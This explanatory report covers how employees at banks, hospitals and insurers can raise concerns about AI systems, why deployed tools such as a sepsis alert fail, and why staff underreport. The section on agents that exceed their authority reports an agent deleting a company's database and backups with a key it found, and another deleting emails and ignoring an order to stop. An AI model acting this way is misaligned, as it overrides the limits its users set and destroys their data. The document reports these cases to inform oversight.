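# How staff at banks, hospitals and insurers can report unsafe AI systems

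## Companies that use AI and the staff who can raise concerns

Banks, hospitals and insurers use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, which patient needs attention next and whether to pay a claim. The employees who work beside these systems are often the first to see one go wrong. Reporting unsafe AI means telling someone who can act on the problem, inside or outside the organisation. The practice developed from the reports of errors and near misses that hospitals have long collected to prevent more of them, and from the hotlines that large companies run for reporting fraud and other misconduct. Most of what researchers know about how well reporting works comes from these older systems, which were not designed for AI.

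### Developers and deployers

A developer is a company that builds an AI system or the model inside it. European Union law calls this company a "provider". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its own work. Staff at a bank, hospital or insurer usually work for a deployer, and the people who could change the model work elsewhere.

Banks commonly use AI for credit scoring, in which software uses what the bank knows about an applicant to score how likely that person is to repay. The European Banking Authority (2025) lists this among banks' uses of AI, along with fraud detection, in which a system monitors transactions in real time and flags unusual ones for an analyst to check. Hospitals use predictive tools that estimate which inpatients are about to deteriorate and raise an alert, and note-writing tools that record a conversation between clinician and patient and draft the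 clinical note. Insurers use claims software that compares a claim with the policy and the medical or accident record, then recommends payment, refusal or review by a person.

AI use is now ordinary in hospitals, financial firms and health insurers. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of US hospitals used AI in 2025; 73% used it to write notes and 70% to predict the course of inpatients' illness. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 British financial firms that answered a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority use AI. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by state regulators in which 84% of 93 American health insurers used AI. Of the companies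 selling individual major medical cover, 68% were using or exploring AI for prior authorisation, the insurer's decision, before a treatment is given, on whether to pay for it.

Much of this software comes from outside. Third parties supply 39% of the AI systems in the British survey, and 53% of those that firms rate as highly material to their business. Hospitals commonly buy AI from their electronic records supplier, other vendors, or both. About half of the hospitals that use AI also told Richwine and colleagues that they had developed some of it themselves, though the researchers think this mostly means adapting a commercial model, such as by rewriting its instructions. EIOPA (2026), the EU's insurance supervisor, found that European insurers using generative AI either buy finished products or build on models that someone else has trained. So a tool on a ward or a claims desk may contain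 one company's language model inside a second company's product, with the hospital's or insurer's own settings on top. An employee who sees a bad answer has little chance of knowing which layer produced it.

Firms, vendors and regulators disagree about who is responsible for that bad answer. In a survey for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated institution, compared with 18% of financial firms and 16% of AI vendors. Firms and vendors more often preferred to decide case by case. The NAIC, the association of American insurance regulators, states in *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation* (2026) that state insurance law applies in the same way whether a person, an algorithm or an outside vendor makes the decision. Hospital staff often cannot find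 out who is responsible. In *AI Comes for Nursing*, Wells and Park (2026) describe nurses who must work with untested tools and have no guidance about who is responsible when one makes an error.

An employee's report normally goes to the deployer, which makes the decision about the patient or customer but may not be able to explain the model, let alone repair it.

### Five kinds of concern

The problems staff notice can be sorted into five groups: wrong outputs, use of a sound tool for the wrong purpose, pressure to follow a tool against professional judgement, systems that act beyond their authority, and false statements about what a tool does.

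The most obvious problem staff can report is a wrong output. Jeff Breslin, a Michigan nurse and a vice president of the union National Nurses United, gave the example of an automated handoff report, which passes a patient from one nurse to the next, that leaves out that the patient has Covid-19. He was speaking when the union published a survey of nurses in 2024. Of the nurses whose employers use automated handoffs, 48% said that the reports did not match their own assessment. That figure is not an error rate, because a mismatch can also mean that the nurse was wrong. The union also has a stake in the argument, since it believes hospitals use such tools to justify thin staffing. Still, the survey suggests that people who have formed their own view of a case can catch this sort of error. A nurse who has just examined the patient is much better placed to do so than a loan officer who sees little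 besides the score.

A tool can also work as its makers intended and still be unsuited to the task. In 2023 UC Davis Health, a hospital system in California, began a trial of the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Melissa Beebe, a nurse on the ward, recalls in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* that managers said it could help catch haemorrhagic strokes (bleeding in the brain) early. Beebe objected that those vital signs change late in such a stroke. The early signs are slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty in rousing the patient. The sensor measures none of these, so testing how accurately it reads a pulse would not have revealed the problem.

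Staff may also be pressed to follow an AI system's output. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, told the same magazine that the hospital's system raised an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse, who was directing the other nurses, told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and refused, fearing that her failing kidneys could not clear the fluid and that it would end up in her lungs. A physician who overheard the argument ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid. Hart's refusal was an override, a staff member's decision to act against an AI system's output. Nothing in the account shows that the alert was wrong about sepsis. The danger came from the protocol, which required fluids after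 the alert, so reporting only that the alert was wrong would have missed it. Some staff cannot even record their disagreement. The Advisory Board (2024) reports that in the 2024 union survey, 40% of nurses at facilities that use automated predictions of patients' outcomes and risks could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement.

The fourth concern is that an AI system does something it isn't authorised to do. This arises mainly with AI agents, systems that can carry out a series of steps towards a goal. For example, an agent that is only allowed to propose a change to a customer's payment limit might make the change itself. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to employers, lists tasks and data access beyond an agent's authorisation first among the new risks. In the British survey, 80% of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions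 had deployed agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Most agents in British finance therefore work within set limits, and staff who know those limits can tell when an agent has crossed one. The breach is still easy to miss, because the unauthorised action may be sensible and harm nobody.

The last item on the list is false statements to customers or regulators. An insurer might tell its regulator that a doctor reviews every refusal when doctors actually approve refusals in batches without opening the files. The software need not have malfunctioned, and the evidence is likely to be in emails, slide decks and regulatory filings, so the person who notices may never have used the tool. Debevoise reports that American authorities remain interested in such claims, which lawyers call "AI-washing", although the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, had brought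 only one AI-related fraud case under its current leadership by March 2026.

### Who can receive a report

An employee can take any of these concerns to a manager, a specialist safety or risk team, a hotline, the board, a regulator or the press. Each is further from the daily work than the one before, and usually has more power over the employer and less knowledge of the tool.

A manager can act immediately. Hart's dispute ended within minutes because someone with authority was close enough to hear it. Talking to a manager is also easy, at least in principle. But the manager may have chosen the tool or given the order, and a conversation leaves no record to refer to if the problem happens again. Raising concerns can also hurt a person's reputation. Beebe felt that managers saw nurses who asked questions about the BioButton as resistant to technology.

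In a hospital, the specialist team is the patient safety department. In a bank, it is the model risk management team, which handles the testing, approval and monitoring of the models the bank relies on. These teams can compare one odd result with others and raise the matter with the developer, which a ward manager or branch manager generally cannot do. They are probably the most useful people to tell about a wrong output. However, reporting to them is slower, and the people judging the complaint may be the ones who approved the system.

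A hotline takes a concern outside the reporter's chain of command and often accepts anonymous reports, which suits complaints about pressure from above. But an anonymous reporter may still be identifiable if, for example, only four people were on shift to see a particular alert, and investigators cannot easily ask an unknown person further questions. Debevoise advises companies to protect anonymous reporters throughout an investigation and, where investigators know a reporter's name, to keep it among the investigators. Reporters cannot check whether companies follow this advice.

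Directors can overrule executives, so the board is the natural place to report a concern about executives, who may, for example, be responsible for a false statement to a regulator. Few employees can contact a director directly, and those who do bypass everyone who decides their pay and promotion.

Regulators can demand documents and impose penalties, which no internal recipient of a report will do to its own employer. Reporting to a regulator may also bring legal protection and, in the United States, sometimes money. The SEC can pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when sanctions exceed $1 million, though its awards fell steeply to $60 million in the 2025 financial year. The Department of Justice makes awards only to people who supply information the government does not already have, and Debevoise warns its clients that this gives staff a reason to go to prosecutors before they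 tell the company. However, someone who reports to a regulator loses control of the timing, may hear nothing for a long while, and may find that the problem, however dangerous, breaks no rule that the regulator enforces.

The press can get a public answer from an organisation that has ignored everyone else. UC Davis Health and Kaiser Permanente, another hospital system whose alerts a nurse criticised, both responded to Scientific American with statements. Going to the press is also the riskiest way to raise a concern. Legal protection is usually narrowest, a careless detail can breach a patient's or customer's confidentiality, and nobody can withdraw a published story. Hart and Beebe gave their names, but one expert in the same article would speak only anonymously, for fear of professional repercussions.

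Staff do not have to follow these steps in order. Before the sensors arrived, Beebe, who was also a union representative, used the union's contract to request a formal discussion with the hospital's leaders. This route skips the manager and involves colleagues, but she got few clear answers. The hospital dropped the BioButton after about a year, saying that its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. It is unclear whether the nurses' objections influenced the decision. Delay often pushes staff to the next step, and Debevoise tells employers to avoid it because frustrated whistleblowers take their complaints outside the organization. None of the steps involves the developer, the only company that may be able to correct the model.

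### Incident reports and whistleblowers' reports

An incident report records a specific event that harmed someone or could have, and is filed in a safety or risk system. A whistleblower is a person who learns of wrongdoing or danger through work and reports it inside or outside the organisation. The definitions overlap, and the same AI fault can lead to an incident report or a whistleblower's report.

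A nurse in Hart's position could report the same event in two ways. She could file an incident report that gives the time of the alert, the state of the patient's kidneys, the instruction she received and the drug the physician ordered instead. She could file it even though nobody was harmed, because somebody could have been. The safety team would read it beside other reports to learn how the alert and the protocol produced a dangerous instruction, and would have little interest in blaming anyone. Or she could report that managers had known for months that the protocol was unsafe for dialysis patients and had told staff to follow it anyway. Because she would be accusing someone, that report would go to compliance officers and lawyers, who would want to know who knew what, and when.

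Who reads a report matters a good deal when it concerns AI. A safety analyst may understand the tool but have no power over the executive who bought it. A lawyer may have influence with that executive but not know how the tool works, which is presumably why Debevoise tells companies to make sure investigators have AI expertise or access to consultants who do. Debevoise also suggests bringing in outside counsel, partly because this strengthens the company's claim to legal privilege, its right to keep the investigation's papers confidential. Staff whose complaints are handled this way may never learn what the investigators found.

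The law protects staff from being punished by their employer for certain reports, called protected disclosures. Whether a report qualifies depends mostly on what it alleges and who receives it, and very little on whether the person reporting thinks of herself as a whistleblower. An incident report can qualify, but if the form has boxes for date, place and equipment, staff may only describe an event, while the law may require an allegation of danger or illegality. For example, a bank analyst who logs that the fraud model has frozen forty accounts by mistake has described a malfunction. If she adds that the bank is falsely telling customers that a person reviewed each case, she has alleged something a regulator could pursue.

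Some concerns hardly fit an incident form. Using a tool for the wrong purpose may produce no event to log until a patient has the stroke that the sensor could not detect, and a false statement to a regulator is made in a document, where no one at a bedside or counter would witness it. Wrong outputs fit the form more easily, but a single bad score seldom looks like wrongdoing. The case for calling it wrongdoing builds only when incident reports accumulate and nobody acts on them. An employee who files an incident report first can still report wrongdoing later, and has a dated record that the organisation knew about the problem.

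## AI failures that show only when a system is in use

A developer tests a system on data it has gathered and against its own definition of success. A hospital or bank then uses the system on its own patients or customers, with its own records, settings and staff habits. The more these conditions differ from those of the developer's test, the less reliably the test result predicts how well the system will work.

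### How a tested system goes wrong

One sepsis prediction product illustrates most of the causes, because researchers have tested it at many hospitals. Epic, an American company that sells electronic patient record systems, offers hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the model's second version across 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems in Michigan, Oregon, Georgia and Ohio.

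A hospital's patients may differ from those in the developer's data. Even if a model distinguishes sick patients from well ones equally reliably everywhere, a smaller share of its alerts will be correct where the illness is rarer. Suppose an alert catches 60% of sepsis cases and also goes off for 10% of patients who don't have sepsis. If 60 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, it goes off 130 times and is right 36 times, or 28%. If only 20 in 1,000 have sepsis, it goes off 110 times and is right 12 times, or 11%. The type of patient matters too. Epic's model did worse in Michigan and Oregon, where the study covered only large referral hospitals, than in the two systems that also treat more ordinary cases. The researchers think this is most likely because infections people bring from home are easier to predict than those that develop in hospital. A credit model trained mostly on salaried borrowers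 could have a similar problem at a bank whose customers are mostly self-employed.

The records an AI system receives in use can also differ from those it was tested on. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the second version of Epic's model draws on nurses' charted assessments, laboratory results and the medicines patients receive, so it depends on what staff enter and when. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count has come back, and hospitals vary in how quickly they can run that test. Patients who developed sepsis within the hour and had no blood count therefore had no usable score. They made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare in Georgia and 30% at the University of Michigan. Sandy Avina, a former insurance claims adjuster, told TechSpot that a smudge on a lawyer's document can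 lead an AI system to invent content. A developer that tested only on clean scans would not find this.

Someone at the deployer also decides how high a score must be to trigger an alert. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have had to set the alert at 14, Oregon at 29, MetroHealth in Ohio at 35 and Emory at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's setting, it would have missed more cases, and its staff might well have welcomed the drop in alerts. Banks make a similar choice about fraud, where a stricter setting stops more fraud but also more genuine payments. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6048841*, a British ruling on a payment that the bank Kroo wrongly flagged, leaves it to each bank's commercial judgement how much risk to accept.

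How well a model suits its setting also changes over time, because customers change, fraudsters learn what triggers an alert, and the tool alters what staff do. For example, a sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics. Researchers commonly use these two orders as a sign of suspected infection, so the alert can help cause a patient to be counted as a sepsis case and then appear to have predicted it. Wong, Currey and colleagues warn that this may have inflated their accuracy figures, although sepsis rates at their four sites stayed level after the new version was introduced. Organisations may also keep using old versions. Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022, but more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first in August 2025.

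Staff also work around bad tools, which can hide the tools' faults. Ahmad Jackson worked in the claims department of a large insurer that had begun using AI to take the first report of a loss. The system often put claims in the wrong category, and adjusters moved the files to the right department and dealt with the faulty summaries. Anyone who reviewed only the finished files would have missed these errors. Glassdoor, a site where employees review their employers, found that 98% of adjusters' comments about AI were critical, compared with 53% across all occupations, as Claims Journal (2026) reported. The comments suggest a lot of irritation that accuracy figures would not capture, but they don't measure error, because adjusters also fear for their jobs, and employment in their occupation fell 21% in the year to May 2026.

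Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, describes bank leaders' concern that bored employees will overlook the mistakes of models that are usually right. Errors that nobody corrects also do not appear in the records, at least until a customer complains.

### The sepsis alert at Michigan Medicine

The first version of Epic's sepsis model is the best-known example of a system that did well in its developer's tests and badly in a hospital. By 2021 hundreds of American hospitals used it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with whether patients had sepsis in 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The model raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of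 the 38,455, and the model missed 1,709 (67%) of those cases.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model detected a third of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Only 183 of the correct alerts were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time, so about one alert in 38 was useful to staff.

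A nurse on a Michigan ward would have seen only some of the sepsis model's failures. About seven of every eight alerts were false, and each false alert meant checking a patient who turned out not to have sepsis, so a nurse could have noticed the problem within a few weeks. Missed cases were harder to notice because nothing appeared on the screen. Staff diagnosed those patients themselves, early or late, as they would have without the software, and had no particular reason to connect the diagnosis with a missing alert. About one in 18 hospitalisations without an alert involved sepsis, and those cases were spread over many wards and ten months. A nurse would probably have complained that the alert went off too often. If managers had responded by raising the threshold, the model would have missed even more patients.

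The Michigan researchers could measure the fault because they had both the scores and the outcomes. They also had to decide what counted as a correct prediction, and their definition differed from Epic's. The usual measure is the area under the curve, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the researchers found 0.63.

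Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal health agencies' and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted.

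Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh said the two sides differed over how to define sepsis and its timing, and did not accuse the company of miscalculating. That seems fair to Epic's statisticians, but Epic's figure mostly measured how well the model agreed with doctors, which doesn't help a hospital that wants to learn about sepsis before its doctors suspect it. No one at a bedside could have discovered this, because the definition was part of the developer's test and never appeared on the screen.

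*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version scored between 0.47 and 0.83 across outside evaluations, so the same product was worse than chance in one setting and strong in another. A hospital would have had to run its own test to know which result to expect.

For the second version, Epic changed the type of model and let each hospital tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both versions side by side, and the new one did better at every site, scoring 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the old version's.

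Michigan again had the lowest figure. With the alert set this way, 13% of its alerts would have been correct, almost the same as the 12% of 2021. But the model would have caught 60% of cases, compared with 33% for its predecessor. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently. Still, a nurse who judged the tool by its false alarms would have found it about as bad as before, even though it missed far fewer patients.

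The researchers advise every hospital to test the model locally before relying on it. Many hospitals don't do this with prediction tools. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* reports that many insurers keep no record of how accurate their models are and never check them for bias. If nobody compares a model's outputs with what actually happened, employees' impressions may be the only evidence of how well it works.

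### Failures at banks and insurers

False alarms are easy to notice in a bank too. The OECD's *Bank AI System Error Locks Customer Account, Triggers Public Backlash in Taiwan* (2025) describes a Taipei bank whose AI system for spotting suspicious transactions froze a customer's account by mistake. The customer protested by making 50 small withdrawals at the counter. Missed fraud also tends to get noticed, because the victim loses money and calls the bank. A wrongly refused loan is much harder to detect, because the bank never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Neither the loan officer nor the developer has an outcome to compare with the score.

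A case at the American car insurer GEICO shows how a tool can cause harm through the procedure built around it. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *AG Sunday and GEICO Agree on Improvements to Remedy Customer Confusion* (2026) describes a new customer in West Philadelphia. GEICO reviews new policies within 60 days, and a tool with AI features picked hers for further checks. The company asked her for more documents and threatened to cancel the policy. She believed she had sent what it asked for, and nobody told her the documents were inadequate. GEICO cancelled the policy, and she went on driving without knowing she was uninsured.

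The state's account does not show that the tool was wrong to select the customer, and a test of its accuracy might have counted the case as a success. The failure came afterwards, and the state learned of it from the customer's complaint. The state's lawyers also worried that the process was likely to confuse lower-income customers in particular. An employee handling one file at a time could not easily have seen that pattern, though someone answering the phones might have wondered why so many callers thought they had already sent their papers. GEICO agreed to give customers another week, accept a single proof of residence and train its customer service staff. The settlement is not an admission that GEICO broke the law.

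Employees at the Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest, could see that an AI system was not having the effect managers expected. In June 2025 the bank introduced a voice bot that asks callers what they need and passes them to the right specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. In July the bank said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because the bot was reducing the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* gives the staff's version, in which calls were rising, managers were offering overtime and team leaders were answering phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank reversed the cuts. The bank told the Cootamundra Herald that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". It did not confirm the union's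 account of the calls, and the union was defending its members' jobs. But the staff answering phones were well placed to know how busy the lines were, and the queue could have grown even if the bot was sorting every call correctly.

### Agents that exceed their authority

Agents add a further difficulty because what they can do depends partly on how each company has set up its files and passwords. In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus, was doing a routine job for a start-up called PocketOS. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, describes how it found an access key while scanning the company's code, used the key to reach the live database, and deleted the database and its backups. It then produced an apology, as Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*. Tests of the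 agent's programming skill would not have predicted this, because the accident depended on a usable key in one company's files, and no developer can reproduce every customer's systems.

An agent can also follow a rule in testing and then break it in use because the real job is bigger. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval. It did so for weeks on a test inbox. On Yue's much larger real inbox, it began deleting messages and carried on after Yue told it to stop. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) suggests that the instruction to wait was lost when the system compressed the mail to fit its working memory. The same article cites an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in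 19.2% of test runs. That rate comes from tests, so it does not estimate how often agents in banks do this.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which AI agents did damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security products. Any such collection is bound to contain mostly failures that are easy to see, such as a deleted database, which the owner notices almost at once. If an agent opens a customer file it has no legitimate reason to read, the only trace may be a line in an access log.

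### What the developer cannot see

To find these failures, a developer has to know what its system did at the organization using it, but contracts often prevent this. Because hospitals and banks handle confidential information, many ask for zero data retention, which means the developer does not store the text that staff send or the answers they receive.

The terms have become more complicated in 2026. In *API and data retention*, its guide for businesses that connect their own software to its models, Anthropic promises customers with a zero-retention agreement that it will not store prompts or responses after returning the answer. But customers must accept 30 days' retention to use its strongest models, the Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 series, unless Anthropic expressly agrees otherwise. Customers who use these models through Amazon's or Google's cloud platforms can have the retained data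 stay there. Anthropic may also keep conversations for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag them. Even with zero retention, it keeps the results of its safety classifiers, programs that label requests as possible misuse.

By default, OpenAI keeps logs that may contain customers' prompts and responses for up to 30 days, but approved customers can have that content left out. It has also introduced Private Safety Processing, which runs automated checks on data that customers can store themselves. OpenAI then receives a narrow safety signal without the underlying text, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

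Developers see less when the software is installed on-premises and runs on the deployer's own computers. The developer may learn only what the contract requires the deployer to send back, perhaps a count of users or an error message when the program crashes. With a downloadable model, the deployer or one of its suppliers copies the model and runs it independently. The developer may not know that a particular hospital uses the model, and cannot withdraw a faulty copy.

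Full logs would not solve the problem either. OpenAI keeps its logs to enforce its usage policies, and an insurance summary that leaves out a broken hip does not breach them. The logs also don't contain the right answer. A log might show a drafted note saying a patient had no allergies, but the nurse who knows about the penicillin reaction corrects the note in the hospital's own records. Some outcomes also take far longer than 30 days to appear, and a bad loan may take a year or more to default. The deployer holds the corrections and outcomes, so the developer depends on someone there to compare them with the system's output and pass on the result.

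### What one employee cannot see

A developer can also detect some failures that an employee cannot. Suppose a note-writing tool makes a certain dangerous mistake once in 10,000 summaries. A clerk who reads 20 summaries a day, 220 days a year, would see it about once every two years and would reasonably take it for a fluke. If the developer's customers together produce a million summaries a day, the mistake occurs 100 times daily. The developer could find the pattern if it can see the summaries and has some way to recognise the wrong ones, such as a record of which sentences users keep correcting.

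Misuse can be spread out in the same way. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of a person who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Colleagues who saw only one of these questions would have no reason to worry, because an honest engineer might ask it, but the two together may point to someone preparing an attack. Anthropic gives a similar reason for its 30-day rule. Both companies' examples concern deliberate misuse, and they don't show that developers routinely search customers' data for ordinary wrong answers, which are what a nurse or adjuster is most likely to report.

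Comparisons between deployers can also reveal a fault that each would miss alone. Researchers found the sepsis model's uneven performance by applying the same method at four health systems, without sharing patient data between sites. An employee at one hospital had nothing to compare the local alert with.

Who can notice a failure therefore depends largely on whether it produces something visible and on who later learns the right answer.

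| Failure | Who is best placed to notice | Why others may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | The nurse, fraud analyst or counter clerk who deals with it | The developer may see the alert but not what happened next |
| Missed case of illness | Hospital analysts or researchers who match scores with diagnoses | Nothing appears on the screen |
| Missed fraud | The customer who loses money, then the bank's fraud team | The payment looked normal when it went through |
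| Wrongly refused loan | Possibly nobody; a bank's model risk team can look for patterns in refusals | Nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid |
| Faulty summary or misread document | The clinician or adjuster who knows the case | Staff correct the file and the error disappears |
| Poor fit with local patients, or a badly set threshold | A specialist team that tests the tool locally, or researchers who compare sites | Staff see too few cases and have no other site for comparison |
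| Gradual loss of accuracy | A team that tracks results over months or years | Each day looks much like the one before |
| Unfair or confusing procedure around the tool | Customers, and the staff who take their calls | The tool's output may be correct |
| Agent that causes visible damage | The owner of the affected system | The developer may have no record of the customer's systems |
| Agent that quietly exceeds its authority | Whoever reviews access logs | The result may look sensible and harm nobody |
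| Rare error | A developer with data from many customers | One employee meets it once, if ever |
| Misuse spread over many conversations | The developer, if it keeps the data or receives a safety signal | Each conversation looks harmless |

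## Why staff often do not report what they see

Many employees who notice a failure don't report it. Hospitals have the best figures on this, because researchers can compare their incident reports with patients' medical records. Those figures cover harm from medical care in general, so they are only a rough guide to how often staff report AI failures.

### How much harm hospitals miss

The capture rate is the share of harmful events that a reporting system records. To calculate it, somebody has to find the events that nobody reported. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) did this for Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, by examining the care of 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. The office found 299 events in which that care had harmed them. It then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting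 or other surveillance systems had recorded those events (HHS OIG, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, 2025).

Replies from 154 hospitals covered 266 patient harm events, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Hospitals missed 49% of the events and recorded 35%. The inspector general could not tell whether they had recorded the other 16%. If these split the same way as the rest, hospitals missed about 58% of the total. Surprisingly, they were no more likely to record serious harm than temporary harm.

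Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* gives the reasons that hospital staff offered for the gaps.

| Reason | Share of missed events |
|---|---|
| Staff did not consider the event to be harm | 46% |
| Staff could not easily distinguish it from the patient's illness | 20% |
| The hospital did not normally record such events | 16% |
| The system should have recorded it | 8% |
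| The harm arose after the patient went home | 4% |

Fierce Healthcare gives 18% for the third reason, but the order is the same. Several hospitals required a record only when harm led to serious injury or death. In the largest group, staff regarded the event as a known complication or side effect. RACmonitor's *Are 25 Percent of Hospital Patients Really Harmed?* objects that the inspector general counts the results of standard treatment as harm, and cites a patient with a broken ankle who became lethargic on opioids. A doctor could reasonably decline to report that. But a hospital that doesn't record expected side effects will also not notice when they become more common. Similarly, if staff expect a note-writing tool to make a few mistakes a day and don't report them, the hospital could fail to notice when the mistakes increase.

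The list of reasons does not include fear, but this is only weak evidence that fear played no part. The hospitals were answering in 2023 about events in 2018, and a hospital is unlikely to tell a federal inspector that its nurses were afraid.

Recording an event often led to no investigation or change. The inspector general had enough information to follow up 48 of the 94 recorded events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of them, and 11 of those investigations led to a change such as staff training or closer monitoring. Hospitals also reported only five of the 15 events that they were required to report to outside bodies.

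An earlier study, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), found a much lower capture rate. It traced harm to Medicare patients discharged in October 2008 and found that staff had not reported 86% of events. The two studies, ten years apart, counted different things. The earlier one counted only incident reports that staff filed, while the later one also counted events that hospitals found by other means. In the later study, reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the recorded events, and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%. Hospitals may therefore have become better at looking for harm without their staff becoming any more willing to report it. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* concludes only that hospitals "may have improved". The Betsy Lehman Center (2025), a patient safety agency in Massachusetts, still estimates that hospitals miss over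 85% of harm.

The 2012 figure is probably the better guide to AI faults, because a hospital, bank or insurer may have no equivalent of the record review to find them and may have to rely on someone speaking up.

### Fear of the consequences

Many employees who keep quiet fear something milder than retaliation (dismissal, demotion or other harm done to someone because they reported). Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees, 30% of them in financial services, about concerns they had kept from their bosses. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. The reason they gave most often was fear that others would see them in a bad light, which would damage relationships they valued. One man in information systems who had raised a concern about some policies was told to shut up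 and that he was becoming a troublemaker.

The interviewees were part-time business students who volunteered for a study they knew was about speaking up, so the finding that 85% had kept silent can't be generalised to all employees. The subject they most often kept silent about was the performance or competence of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% mentioned, and 35% mentioned problems with how the organisation worked. A complaint about an AI system can easily involve both, especially if the boss chose the system.

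Some nurses keep quiet even when their own health is at risk. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* covers 232 nurses who had not reported contact with patients' blood or other fluids, which can transmit infection. Of these, 44.8% felt strongly that others would blame them or judge them careless, and 42.2% feared for their appraisal, contract or promotion. Only 22% gave much weight to the idea that the risk was negligible. When asked for their single most important reason, however, the nurses gave varied answers. The most common, at 13.8%, was that reporting took too long or was too complicated. Fear of blame and not knowing how or where to report followed at 12.5% each. An organisation could therefore get more staff to report by providing a short form and an obvious place to send it. This matters for AI because a claims clerk may not know whether to report a bad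 AI summary to the IT helpdesk, the supplier or the risk team.

Employees also learn from what happens to colleagues who report. In *Breaking the silence*, a study of mistreatment at work, an interviewee described a colleague who reported a supervisor for verbal abuse. Nothing happened to the supervisor, but managers began to document the colleague's every small mistake. The colleague's performance rating fell, and a promotion went to someone else. "After that, nobody reports anything," the interviewee said. This is one person's account, but it illustrates why a count of retaliation cases understates the damage. A single case can stop everyone who hears of it from reporting, which leaves no one else to retaliate against.

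A promise of anonymity may not reassure people in small teams. In *Workplace bullying, speak-up climate and perceived patient safety compromise among radiographers*, British radiographers wrote that people in small departments could work out who had complained.

Fear of speaking up also depends on who is present. In *Adaptation and validation of a Korean version*, a study of a questionnaire on speaking up about patient safety, 41.1% of 314 participants named negative reactions as a barrier, and 33.8% said it was difficult to speak when patients or relatives were present. AI alerts often appear at the bedside, where staff would have to object in front of the patient.

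Psychological safety is the belief that one can raise a problem or admit a mistake without being punished or embarrassed. A person's rank affects it. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan ran a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees in many industries. According to NYU Stern, they found that people who felt they had little power relative to others at work were more likely to withhold concerns. The experiment strengthens this finding, because surveys alone cannot rule out that people feel powerless because they have kept quiet. The employees who deal most closely with AI outputs, such as ward nurses, call-centre staff and claims clerks, tend to have little power.

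### Belief that nothing will change

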